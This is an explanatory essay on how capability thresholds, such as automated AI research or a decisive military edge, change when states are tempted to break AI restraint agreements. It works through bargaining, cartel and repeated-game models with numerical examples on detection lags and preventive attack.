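# Capability thresholds and the timing of incentives to break AI restraint agreements

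## Thresholds, restraint and defection: the basic problem

A restraint agreement is a promise between rivals, such as states or companies, to limit or slow some kind of AI development. It may be a signed treaty or an informal understanding. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of mental work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, observe that most critics of the ban argued it was not feasible. These critics said that states might well be better off if all of them stopped, but that each would have a reason to carry on while the others held back.

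Defection means breaking a restraint agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage. Suppose two states have kept such an agreement for three years. If each extra bit of AI capability is worth about as much as the last, their temptation to defect stays about the same from year to year. It changes over time if there is a capability threshold, a level of AI capability at which the payoff to its holder jumps instead of rising smoothly. A state far below the threshold gains little by defecting, but a state just below it could gain a great deal from a few months of secret work. An agreement that had looked solid could then come under strain even though neither government had changed its aims.

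### Where the payoff might jump

Writers on the subject most often name two such thresholds. One is automated AI research, the point at which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how this could make a lead self-reinforcing. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the workforce that builds the next systems, and those better systems would enlarge it again. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, but once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single company's computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but people did much of the work in that loop and set its pace.

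Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists measure the balance with a number r, the returns to research effort. Under full automation, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) places the critical point where the loop can speed up progress without any growth in computing power or human staff. It also gives a reason the gains might arrive late. Making AI cheaper to run multiplies its output on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need people then hold up everything else, so much of the gain may have to wait until AI can do those too.

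A loop of this kind need not produce a sudden jump. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot become near-vertical unless the time each cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Chan and colleagues point out that training runs can now take three months or more. While they take that long, a self-sustaining loop would produce steep growth rather than a jump. Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Whether AI payoffs really have a step also depends partly on how they are measured.

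The other threshold is a decisive military capability, which gives its holder a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms on every rival. Some definitions are stricter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in requiring a lead that makes complete world domination possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. In the terms of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), such a lead could take the world from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

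Military power usually grows by degrees, but a small gain in AI capability could produce a sudden jump. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives an example from military planning. Many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive at first and turn bad only several decisions later. If a trap closes at the sixth decision, a planning system that can see only five decisions ahead will miss it, while one that can see six will avoid it. A small gain in planning depth, which might come from somewhat more computing power, would then let one side set traps that the other cannot avoid.

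*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive advantage over a great power. The gain in military capability must come very fast, because otherwise rivals will keep rough parity with their own projects or interfere before the leader finishes. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can meet the second condition. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the leader would need either a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender could add decoys, hide bombs on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. North Korea's nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion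 despite its tiny economy.

This is a strong argument against a sudden jump in the power to conquer a nuclear state, but a weaker one against smaller jumps. Fearon allows that disabling an enemy's military communications with AI could greatly help conventional forces for a time. Leaders who expect a jump have a reason to defect even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about the threshold matter more for stability than where it lies or what crossing it would bring. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to succeed will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

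The two thresholds may also be connected. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use an explosion of AI research to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects something similar, a "phase change" in AI development after which the leader can keep its lead permanently.

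Laws and company policies contain a different kind of threshold, which people set and can change. A law may attach duties to every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a company may promise extra safeguards once a model passes a certain test of dangerous skills. Chan and colleagues, for instance, propose stricter reporting for companies whose systems exceed some level of research ability, and leave policymakers to weigh where to set that level. Exceeding a legal limit by one operation does not change the payoff from defection. A regulatory threshold therefore does not show where that payoff jumps, though there may be good reasons to set the threshold well below a suspected jump, so that duties begin while the temptation to defect is still weak.

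### A step and a slope in numbers

A simple curve shows how much the shape of the payoff matters. Let k be a state's AI capability on an arbitrary scale, and let its worth to the state be

V(k) = 100 / (1 + exp(−(k − 50)/s)).

The worth rises from about 0 to about 100, passing 50 at k = 50, and s sets how abruptly it rises. With s = 1, nearly all of the rise happens between k = 45 and k = 55, which is close to a step, whereas with s = 10 it spreads from k = 0 to k = 100. The slope of the curve approximates the worth of one more unit of capability.

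| Capability k | Worth of one more unit, s = 1 (step) | Worth of one more unit, s = 10 (slope) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | almost nothing | about 1 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0.005 | 2 |

As k rises from 30 to 50, the temptation increases by a factor of about two and a half with the gentle curve, and from zero to 25 with the steep one.

A defector would normally advance by more than one unit, because it keeps advancing until its rival finds out and responds effectively. That delay is the detection lag, and the progress made during it is the head start. With a head start of five units on the steep curve, a state that defects at k = 30 and reaches 35 gains practically nothing, while a state that goes from 47 to 52 gains 83 of the 100 points available. On the gentle curve, the same two moves gain about 6 and 12 points. Defecting at k = 30 is therefore more tempting on the gentle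 curve, and a sharp threshold makes an agreement easier to keep early on but much harder to keep later.

The formula assumes that A's payoff depends on A's own level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this. Perhaps no single level is decisive, and a state dominates only if it has reached, say, level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Then k should stand for A's lead over B, and if the two start out equal, a short burst of cheating gains A little because B stays close behind. Large leads are also hard to keep when competitors can steal a finished model or train their own on its answers. The case for a sudden temptation to cheat is therefore strongest if a particular level of capability is decisive, or if crossing it quickly produces a large lead, as automated AI research might.

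The shape of the curve also matters to a state that has fallen behind. Pruet and colleagues argue that a lagging state has little reason to attack its rival's AI programme if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but a much stronger reason if a decisive advantage may arrive abruptly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to disable a threatening project rather than accept a large disadvantage.

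### The choice the rivals face

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of A and B. The table gives A's payoffs in each, and B's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and those for the coordination game come from Katzke and Futerman. The type of game depends only on the order of the payoffs within each column.

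| What happens | A's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in the coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| A defects, B holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| A holds back, B defects | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by defecting whatever B does. Defecting gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B defects. B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

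In the coordination game, often called a stag hunt after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, A does best by doing whatever B does. Mutual restraint is stable if each side trusts the other enough. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that B will too. Katzke and Futerman think this game fits superintelligence. They rate solo defection far below mutual restraint because a race could start a war or end in loss of control over the AI, and even a state that won could see its own political institutions destroyed.

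The two models differ in whether a state gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because they doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. With these payoffs, though, a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back. The payoff for racing alone would have to fall below 3 before restraint became the better response to restraint.

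A capability threshold can change that payoff over time. If the reward for solo defection in the coordination game rises from 2 to 11, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trust might be enough to keep two states restrained for years, then stop being enough as the threshold approaches. This assumes that the prize grows faster than the danger, which Katzke and Futerman would dispute. They argue that AI could confer a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that this is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.

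Real rivals meet more than once. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a defector gains 1 point in the round it cheats, but if its rival then defects in return, it loses 1 point in every later round. Repeated play can sustain cooperation if there are later rounds and the players care enough about them. Patell and Guest note that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings. This works only if the injured state can still respond, and a defector with a decisive advantage could prevent that.

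The result is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Patell and Guest study a promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage and then break the promise. Its good conduct until then would be little evidence that it meant to comply. A promise not to build the AI in the first place has the same problem.

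### When temptation peaks, and what uncertainty does

In the example with the steep curve, both states knew that the threshold was at k = 50, but no real government knows where the threshold is. This raises the questions of when the incentive to defect peaks and how uncertainty about the threshold affects agreements that rivals make far from it.

The existing answers do not fully agree. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the rivals are neck and neck, which could happen at any distance from a threshold. In the same model, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees the long ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives as the main source of danger, because states may misjudge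 each other's capabilities and intentions. Both could be right, since a state can be unsure whether superintelligence is achievable and how close its rival is to achieving it.

The incentive to break agreements can peak at a different time from actual breaches, because a breach also requires opportunity. Incentive is what a state would gain by defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures it as the increase in the first defector's chance of winning the race. Opportunity is whether the state can defect at all, and in particular whether it can get far enough before anyone responds. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, because others could see the data centres being built. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost no sign visible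 from outside.

Defection also requires a decision. Mueller makes a similar distinction about war, arguing that a motive to attack leads to an attack only if leaders also judge that force is worth the risks. A state at k = 49 may keep its promise because inspectors are in the building, or because its leaders don't believe anything special happens at 50. Another may defect at k = 30, when there is little to gain, because it wrongly thinks its rival already has. An agreement that has held for ten years is therefore weak evidence that nobody wanted to break it.

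## Bargaining models: why a sudden shift in power breaks agreements in advance

The idea of a commitment problem comes from research on the causes of war. War is costly, so some peaceful settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. One reason states might still fail to settle, James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that power may be about to shift. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise to keep today's division of territory or wealth, but nobody can enforce that promise once the state is able to demand more. Its rival foresees this and may fight while its chances are still good.

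In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same logic in models of coups, civil wars and ordinary party politics. A party that rarely wins elections may use its time in office to protect its policies with procedures that its opponents cannot undo, even though these procedures make the policies less effective. "Fighting" in these models can therefore represent any inefficient step that secures a share of the benefits before the other side gets stronger. For a state in a restraint agreement, that step might be an attack on its rival's data centres or a crash AI programme of its own.

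### When the declining side prefers to fight

Suppose that A and B share a yearly flow of benefits, and count the whole flow as 1. If they fight now, A wins with probability p and takes everything from then on, and otherwise B does. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the flow. Next year A's chance of winning will rise by Δ and stay there. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), compares B's two options:

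1. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year.
2. If B waits, A could expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year from a later war, so A will accept nothing less. From next year on, that leaves B at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

A could also let B have all of this year's benefits as compensation, but a single year hardly counts if both states care a lot about the future. B then prefers to fight now if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

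Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what B loses by letting power shift, and the right side is what war destroys. Powell also gives a general version, the inefficiency condition:

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > T − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

Here M_A(t) is the most A can guarantee itself from period t onwards, whatever B does, and M_B(t) is the same for B. T is the total value of present and future benefits, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the states give to the next period relative to this one. A costly break is certain if A's guaranteed amount grows by more than the surplus left after each side has taken its guaranteed amount.

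Let p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and Δ = 0.4, so that A's chance of winning jumps from 30% to 70% in one year. Then Δ(1 − d) is 0.32, which is more than d, so B fights. B expects 0.56 a year from war and at most 0.44 from waiting. A expects only 0.24 a year from war, so both would prefer a permanent split of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. But a year later A could get 0.56 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe that A would still settle for 0.4.

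If the same shift takes ten years, at 0.04 a year, each year's Δ(1 − d) is only 0.032, far below 0.2, and the condition never holds. This is why Powell stresses large and rapid shifts. He doubts that differences in economic growth change military power fast enough to cause war in this way. An AI capability threshold might, if crossing it changed the balance within a year or so.

### The break comes before the shift

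In the one-year example, B attacks while A is still weak. Once A's chance of winning has reached 70%, the shift B wanted to prevent has already happened, and a war would give B only 0.24 a year. For a restraint agreement, this means the danger can peak just before a state crosses the threshold, and the state that fears losing may be the first to break its promise. Suppose A is two units of capability below the threshold and B is ten below. Even if A is complying fully, B may abandon the agreement because it expects A to defect in the end, and inspectors who watched only A would miss this.

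B also needs an effective option. If it is too far behind to catch up, it gains little by racing and would have to slow A down instead. This is why some proposals would enforce limits by threatening sabotage. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have studied a similar choice, in which a rival must decide whether to strike a nuclear weapons programme before it succeeds.

Evenly matched states can face the same problem without any outside change in power. Powell considers a case in which striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being struck first lowers it by f. A state that holds back gives its rival that advantage. Patient states will then fight if 2f(1 − d) > d, so when d = 0.2, they fight if f is above 0.125. A large head start from secret AI work could have the same effect, leading each side to defect mainly out of fear of being second.

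### Slow shifts and patient states

Powell's condition guarantees a break, but a break can also happen without it. Colin Krainin replied in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, and that the war can start after the shift has begun.

The ten-year example shows how this is possible. Each annual step is too small to fight over, but B can foresee their combined effect. By the tenth year, A will be able to insist on 0.56 a year permanently. In the meantime, A can offer B at most the whole flow of benefits for those ten years. The table gives B's average yearly payoff, with later years weighted less. The figures for waiting are the most B could get if peace lasts.

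| How much less each year counts than the one before | B fights at once | B waits, shift takes one year | B waits, shift takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

B keeps the peace if it discounts the future by 5% a year, because ten good years then make up for its later weakness. At a discount rate of 1%, the later weakness outweighs those ten years, and B attacks even though the shift is slow.

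War can start after the shift has begun if power moves slowly at first and then speeds up. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise by one percentage point this year and by 40 points some years later. If B waits a year, it would get 0.008 less from a war in each later year, but it keeps most of this year's benefits instead of the 0.56 that a war would leave. With the 5% discount rate, B does better by waiting for now and attacking just before the large increase.

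Powell describes a second mechanism that requires no shift in power, in which a state attacks because it cannot bear the cost of deterring its rival forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready to outmatch a Soviet attack might eventually drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Permanently monitoring a rival's AI programme could be a similar burden, though probably a much smaller one.

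An agreement between states far from any threshold could still fail if one of them expected to decline steadily for decades. But a sharp threshold makes failure depend less on how patient leaders are. In the table, the one-year shift leads to an attack at both discount rates, while the ten-year shift leads to one at only one rate.

### Why a rising state might limit its own power

So far, neither state has been able to change A's growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why A would not agree to grow less. He proves that in a two-state model where both sides know everything relevant, war never occurs if they can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the benefits. In the example, A could accept a limit that kept its chance of winning at 50%. Then Δ(1 − d) would be 0.16, less than 0.2, so B would no longer gain by attacking. A could expect at least 0.4 a year,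 compared with 0.24 from a war.

States have limited their own strength to avoid provoking an attack. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his country's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's for this reason. A restraint agreement on AI would be a bargain of the same type, but its limits might be easier to reverse, since a navy takes years to build and a state that had only left its computing hardware idle could switch it back on.

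Chadefaux also explains that such bargains fail when a capability, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be acquired in small steps. If A can only stay at 30% or jump to 70%, it has to concede either too much or too little. A sharp AI threshold would create this difficulty, because stopping just below it would leave A able to cross it quickly. Powell similarly notes that a small territorial concession can change the military balance abruptly if it includes a mountain pass. In the main version of his model, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 in the example, to make war certain. But a jump of any size can be enough if the dissatisfied state also dictates the terms of each offer and both sides are patient.

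The same resources may also provide wealth and power. Chadefaux suggests that China might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. In his model, this can lead to war if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state will not make large sacrifices now for later gains. This is a serious problem for AI because the systems useful in war may be much the same as those that bring in revenue.

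Other obstacles come from outside the two-state bargain. Anything A gives up to satisfy B also weakens A against a third state, C. Concessions may also harm leaders at home. When Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi accepted naval limits in 1930, the army and many right-wing politicians saw it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even if a leader survives making a concession, a successor may cancel it.

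### Hidden programmes and mistaken attacks

A's decision to build up its power may be hard to see. Monteiro points out in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely produces a large and rapid shift by itself, and that most such shifts come from military investment. A weapons programme usually takes years to produce results, which gives the rival time to strike first.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows that peace prevails if state B can see perfectly whether state A is investing in a military programme. A knows that B would attack before the programme paid off, so A never starts one. If A can hide the programme, it may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the new balance of power as an accomplished fact. B knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

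The example gives a rough idea of how much suspicion is enough. Suppose B thinks there is a probability q that A has a secret programme that would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 70%. If no programme exists, the balance stays as it is. With patient states, and no chance to learn more before deciding, B attacks if

qΔ(1 − d) > d.

With d = 0.2, B attacks once q exceeds about 63%. If war destroyed only 10% of the benefits, the threshold would fall to 28%, and at that level of suspicion almost three in four attacks would be mistakes. A less destructive way of disabling a rival's AI programme could therefore make attacks on innocent states more common.

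Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the Iraq War. The United States invaded in 2003 partly because it suspected Iraq of rebuilding its weapons programmes, but the search afterwards found no active nuclear weapons programme. A secret AI project could be even harder to rule out if it ran on computers that a company also used for ordinary business, because B would need to know what the computers were doing as well as where they were.

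### Preventive attack in a race for AGI

The September 2025 RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues applies these worries to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of mental work. Karl Mueller regards preventive attack as the most relevant path from an AGI race to war. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers, and the methods could range from missiles to undetected sabotage. A state that already had AGI might also attack to stop others from catching up.

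But Mueller thinks deterrence may well hold. Leaders seldom knowingly take large risks when they go to war, and a major strike on a nuclear power would be an enormous risk, so d is large in the model. He worries more about small attacks whose perpetrators can hope to stay hidden, because retaliation requires knowing whom to punish. He also notes that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case it would have little reason to attack their work.

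Miles Brundage is more pessimistic. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons could feel overwhelming pressure to strike first, even on incomplete information. The Cold War powers had years to work out how to deter each other, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state in that position would face, or at least believe it faced, a large Δ within a very short period.

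Fearon doubts that AI can undo nuclear deterrence, which implies a small Δ between nuclear powers. He therefore sees no case for attacking a rival merely to stop it from reaching AGI first. He also thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, but worries more that two states in a severe crisis might each fear that the other was about to strike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe likewise expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones too close together for the leader to remake the international order.

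The clearest disagreement is about uncertainty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a leader who is unsure how large its advantage is, or how long it will last, has less reason to do anything dramatic with it. Kreps sees uncertainty as the main danger and argues that faster development could be safer if rivals could observe one another's progress. These claims concern different decisions, namely whether a leader exploits its advantage and how a rival reacts to what it fears.

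The bargaining models support only part of Kreps's remedy. Openness can prevent an attack based on a false suspicion, and it can deter a programme that A has not yet started. It does not help if A's rise is certain and nobody can stop it. In the first example, B attacks because it knows everything about A. Faster development could also make matters worse by making the same shift in power happen in fewer years.

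## Models of repeated restraint and of races: how temptation changes with distance

In the bargaining models, agreements fail because power is about to shift. Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree, often tacitly, to keep prices high. No court enforces such an agreement, so it lasts only while each firm expects to lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by cheating today.

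Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, showed that firms are most tempted to cheat on a price agreement when demand is high. Suppose two firms share a market, and each earns 10 a year while both keep the price high. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns nearly 20 that year, but from then on the two compete so hard that neither makes a profit. If future cooperation is worth 25 to each firm, cheating gains nearly 10 and loses 25. In a boom year, when each firm could earn 30 at the high price, cheating gains nearly 30, which is more than the 25 it loses. The earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), assumes that each year's demand is independent of the last, so a boom raises the gain from cheating without making future cooperation more valuable.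 It also assumes that the firms learn what everyone did as soon as each period ends.

Firms that understand this can save the cartel by lowering their prices in a boom, which leaves less to gain from undercutting. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for the theory among railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement producers. A restraint agreement could similarly permit more AI development when the temptation to cheat is high, although that would also bring the threshold closer.

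A firm deciding whether to cheat on a cartel weighs the immediate gain against the future profits it would lose. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, agree that the gain is greatest during booms, but they find that firms have most difficulty colluding during recessions, when a price war would cost them little in lost profits. Near an AI capability threshold, the gain from defecting may rise while the amount of future cooperation left to lose shrinks. A cartel that gets through a boom returns to normal business afterwards, but AI rivals may not return to normal once one of them has a decisive advantage.

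### A race that can end in any round

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models AI development as a repeated game between two countries. In each round, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that takes less care over risks. The game ends when AGI arrives, and p is the probability that it does not arrive in a given round. The hazard is the chance that someone crosses the threshold in the next round, given that nobody has crossed it yet, and it equals 1 − p.

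The payoffs are as follows. (A and B are amounts here, not states.)

- The first country to develop AGI gets A, and the other gets B from adopting the technology later.
- Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to x, which is less than one half.
- If AGI arrives while either country is accelerating, both pay a cost c, which represents catastrophic risks such as losing control of the AI.
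- In a round without AGI, each country earns C from ordinary AI progress if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns F.

Accelerating alone adds G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, then G is 2. If the game is played only once, it is a prisoner's dilemma when G is larger than c and a coordination game when G is smaller.

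In the repeated game, the countries can threaten permanent punishment. Both keep to the baseline, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from the next round onwards. Cooperation then holds if

(C − D)p/(1 − p) + c > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by defecting. The country gives up the extra income from mutual restraint, C − D, for the p/(1 − p) rounds it can expect before AGI arrives, and it takes on the cost c. The right side is what the country gains in the single round before its rival responds. If AGI arrives in that round, the gain is G; otherwise it is F − D.

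Let G = 2, c = 1, C − D = 0.2 and F − D = 1.

| Hazard per round | Expected rounds before AGI | Loss from defecting | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4.8 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 36% | 1.8 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The agreement fails once the hazard passes about 36%. The gain from defecting rises only slowly in these figures, and most of the change comes from the defector having less future cooperation to lose. A defector gives up many profitable rounds at a hazard of 5% but only about one at 50%.

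The limit depends heavily on c, the cost of haste. If c falls to 0.5, the agreement fails at a hazard of about 22%, and if c is 2 or more, it never fails. The agreement in this example also requires the threat of punishment, because if each country had to choose one pace at the start and stick to it, accelerating would be the better reply to restraint at every level of hazard.

Two simplifications limit what the model can show about timing. In the model, accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, whereas a real race would presumably bring it forward. More importantly, Abraham and colleagues hold p constant and leave a changing p to future work. Each row of the table therefore describes a separate world with a permanent hazard, rather than a stage in one world where both countries can see the hazard climbing from 5% to 50%.

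### The detection lag

In this model, the detection lag is one round. If a round is a year, the agreement in the example fails at an annual hazard of 36%. If faster detection let the countries respond within three months, and the income earned per round were cut to a quarter to match, the limit would be 46% a quarter. The same agreement would then survive until the chance of AGI arriving within a year reached about 92%.

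Onni Aarne and James Petrie approach the detection lag differently in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They ask whether states would keep an agreement that relied on special processors attached to AI chips, which could prove to other countries how the owner was using them. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, and losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Three other quantities decide whether a state would defect:

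- U(W) is the worth of winning the race.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance of winning for the state that defects first.

Neither state gains by defecting as long as

U(W)(1 − P(doom))P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W), the utility of winning, and 0.1 for P(doom). With these values, a state would defect only if it believed that its chance of winning by doing so, P(W|D), was above 0.74. They argue that good verification could detect violations quickly enough to keep the chance below that.

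Their choice of U(W) is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value victory at between 2 and 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would value it at near 1. For P(doom), they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher without international coordination.

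Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe therefore makes defection look worse than it is. The model also implies that if P(doom) is high enough (above one third when U(W) is 1.5), a state would never defect, however likely it was to win. In practice, a defector with a very large lead could slow down and use some of that lead to make its AI safer.

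The model has no clock, so it can't say when P(W|D) would reach 0.74. The following formula is an illustration added here, not part of Aarne and Petrie's model:

P(W|D) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (detection lag / time left).

The time left is how long a state would take to reach the threshold at full speed. If the rival responds instantly, the race that follows is even. If the rival's lag in responding is as long as the time left, the defector crosses the threshold before the rival responds and is certain to win. The table gives the time left at which the agreement fails, with P(doom) at 0.1.

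| Detection lag | Fails when U(W) = 1.5 | Fails when U(W) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months from the threshold | 9 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 27 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 54 months |

With a three-month lag, the agreement lasts until about 6 months before the threshold if U(W), the value of victory, is 1.5, but only until 27 months before it if U(W) is 2. Halving the lag halves these times. If U(W) is above about 2.2, no improvement in detection can help, because even an evenly matched race is then worth more than restraint. Fear of catastrophe can offset the appeal of victory. If U(W) is 2 but P(doom) is one third, the agreement again lasts until 6 months before the threshold.

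These dates depend on a straight-line formula, which is a crude guess, but the formula does separate calendar time from distance to the threshold. If an agreement completely froze AI development, the time left before the threshold would stay the same each year, and so would the temptation to break the agreement. If the agreement only slowed development, or left out chip design and research on algorithms, the time left could shrink even while both states complied fully.

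### When both sides see the breakdown coming

These calculations are about whether a state would cheat on an agreement it otherwise expected to last. A state that expects the agreement to fail anyway has less to lose and may defect earlier.

The agreement in the RAND example never begins if the hazard is rising and both countries know that it will pass the limit in round 20 and that both will accelerate from then on. In round 19, neither country has any future cooperation to lose, and accelerating alone in that round would gain it between 0.8 and 1, whatever the hazard, so both accelerate. Both then accelerate in round 18 for the same reason, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Abraham and colleagues note the same result for a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds.

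The whole agreement unravels in this example because a country gains from cheating within a single round, even when AGI is far off. A country that accelerates alone immediately earns a good income from better AI products. Suppose instead that F − D is 0, so that accelerating alone brings no more income than a race would. Restraint is then the better reply to restraint whenever the hazard is below about 17%, even if both countries are sure that the agreement will collapse later. If the hazard were constant, the same payoffs would support cooperation up to a hazard of about 57%. The agreement breaks down much earlier when the countries foresee its collapse, but it still covers the years when the threshold is far away.

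The detection lag affects how far back the unravelling goes. In the illustration based on Aarne and Petrie's model, with U(W) at 1.5 and a three-month lag, a state that waits for the collapse can expect an even race worth about 0.68. Defecting first would raise that to 0.84 at 12 months from the threshold, but only to 0.71 at 60 months. Even a modest benefit from the remaining years of restraint would outweigh the small advantage at 60 months, but the benefit would have to be several times larger to outweigh the advantage at 12 months.

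Backward induction also requires a known final round. If neither country knows in which round the agreement will fail, each round of restraint preserves some chance of another, and the countries have no fixed endpoint from which to reason backward. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies could therefore help an agreement survive, although it could also hide how close a rival is to crossing it.

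Real governments may not reason back through twenty rounds, but they might reason back through one or two. If officials on both sides expect a pact to lapse next year, each side has reason to wonder what the other is already preparing.

### The gap between the rivals

The same backward reasoning can end a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, considers two firms that want the same patent. Research is profitable for one firm alone, but both would lose money if neither ever gave up. One firm starts earlier, and the other can never overtake it in experience. The leader will therefore be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower knows it would have to quit then, so it quits at once, however small the leader's head start.

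This result depends on the follower having no way to get ahead. If research has several stages, a lucky breakthrough in the first stage can put the follower in the lead, so both firms may compete. Both may also compete if each observes the other's research with a delay, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. This competition disappears as the delay shrinks to zero. A long detection delay therefore encourages a weaker competitor to stay in a race, just as it encourages cheating on an agreement.

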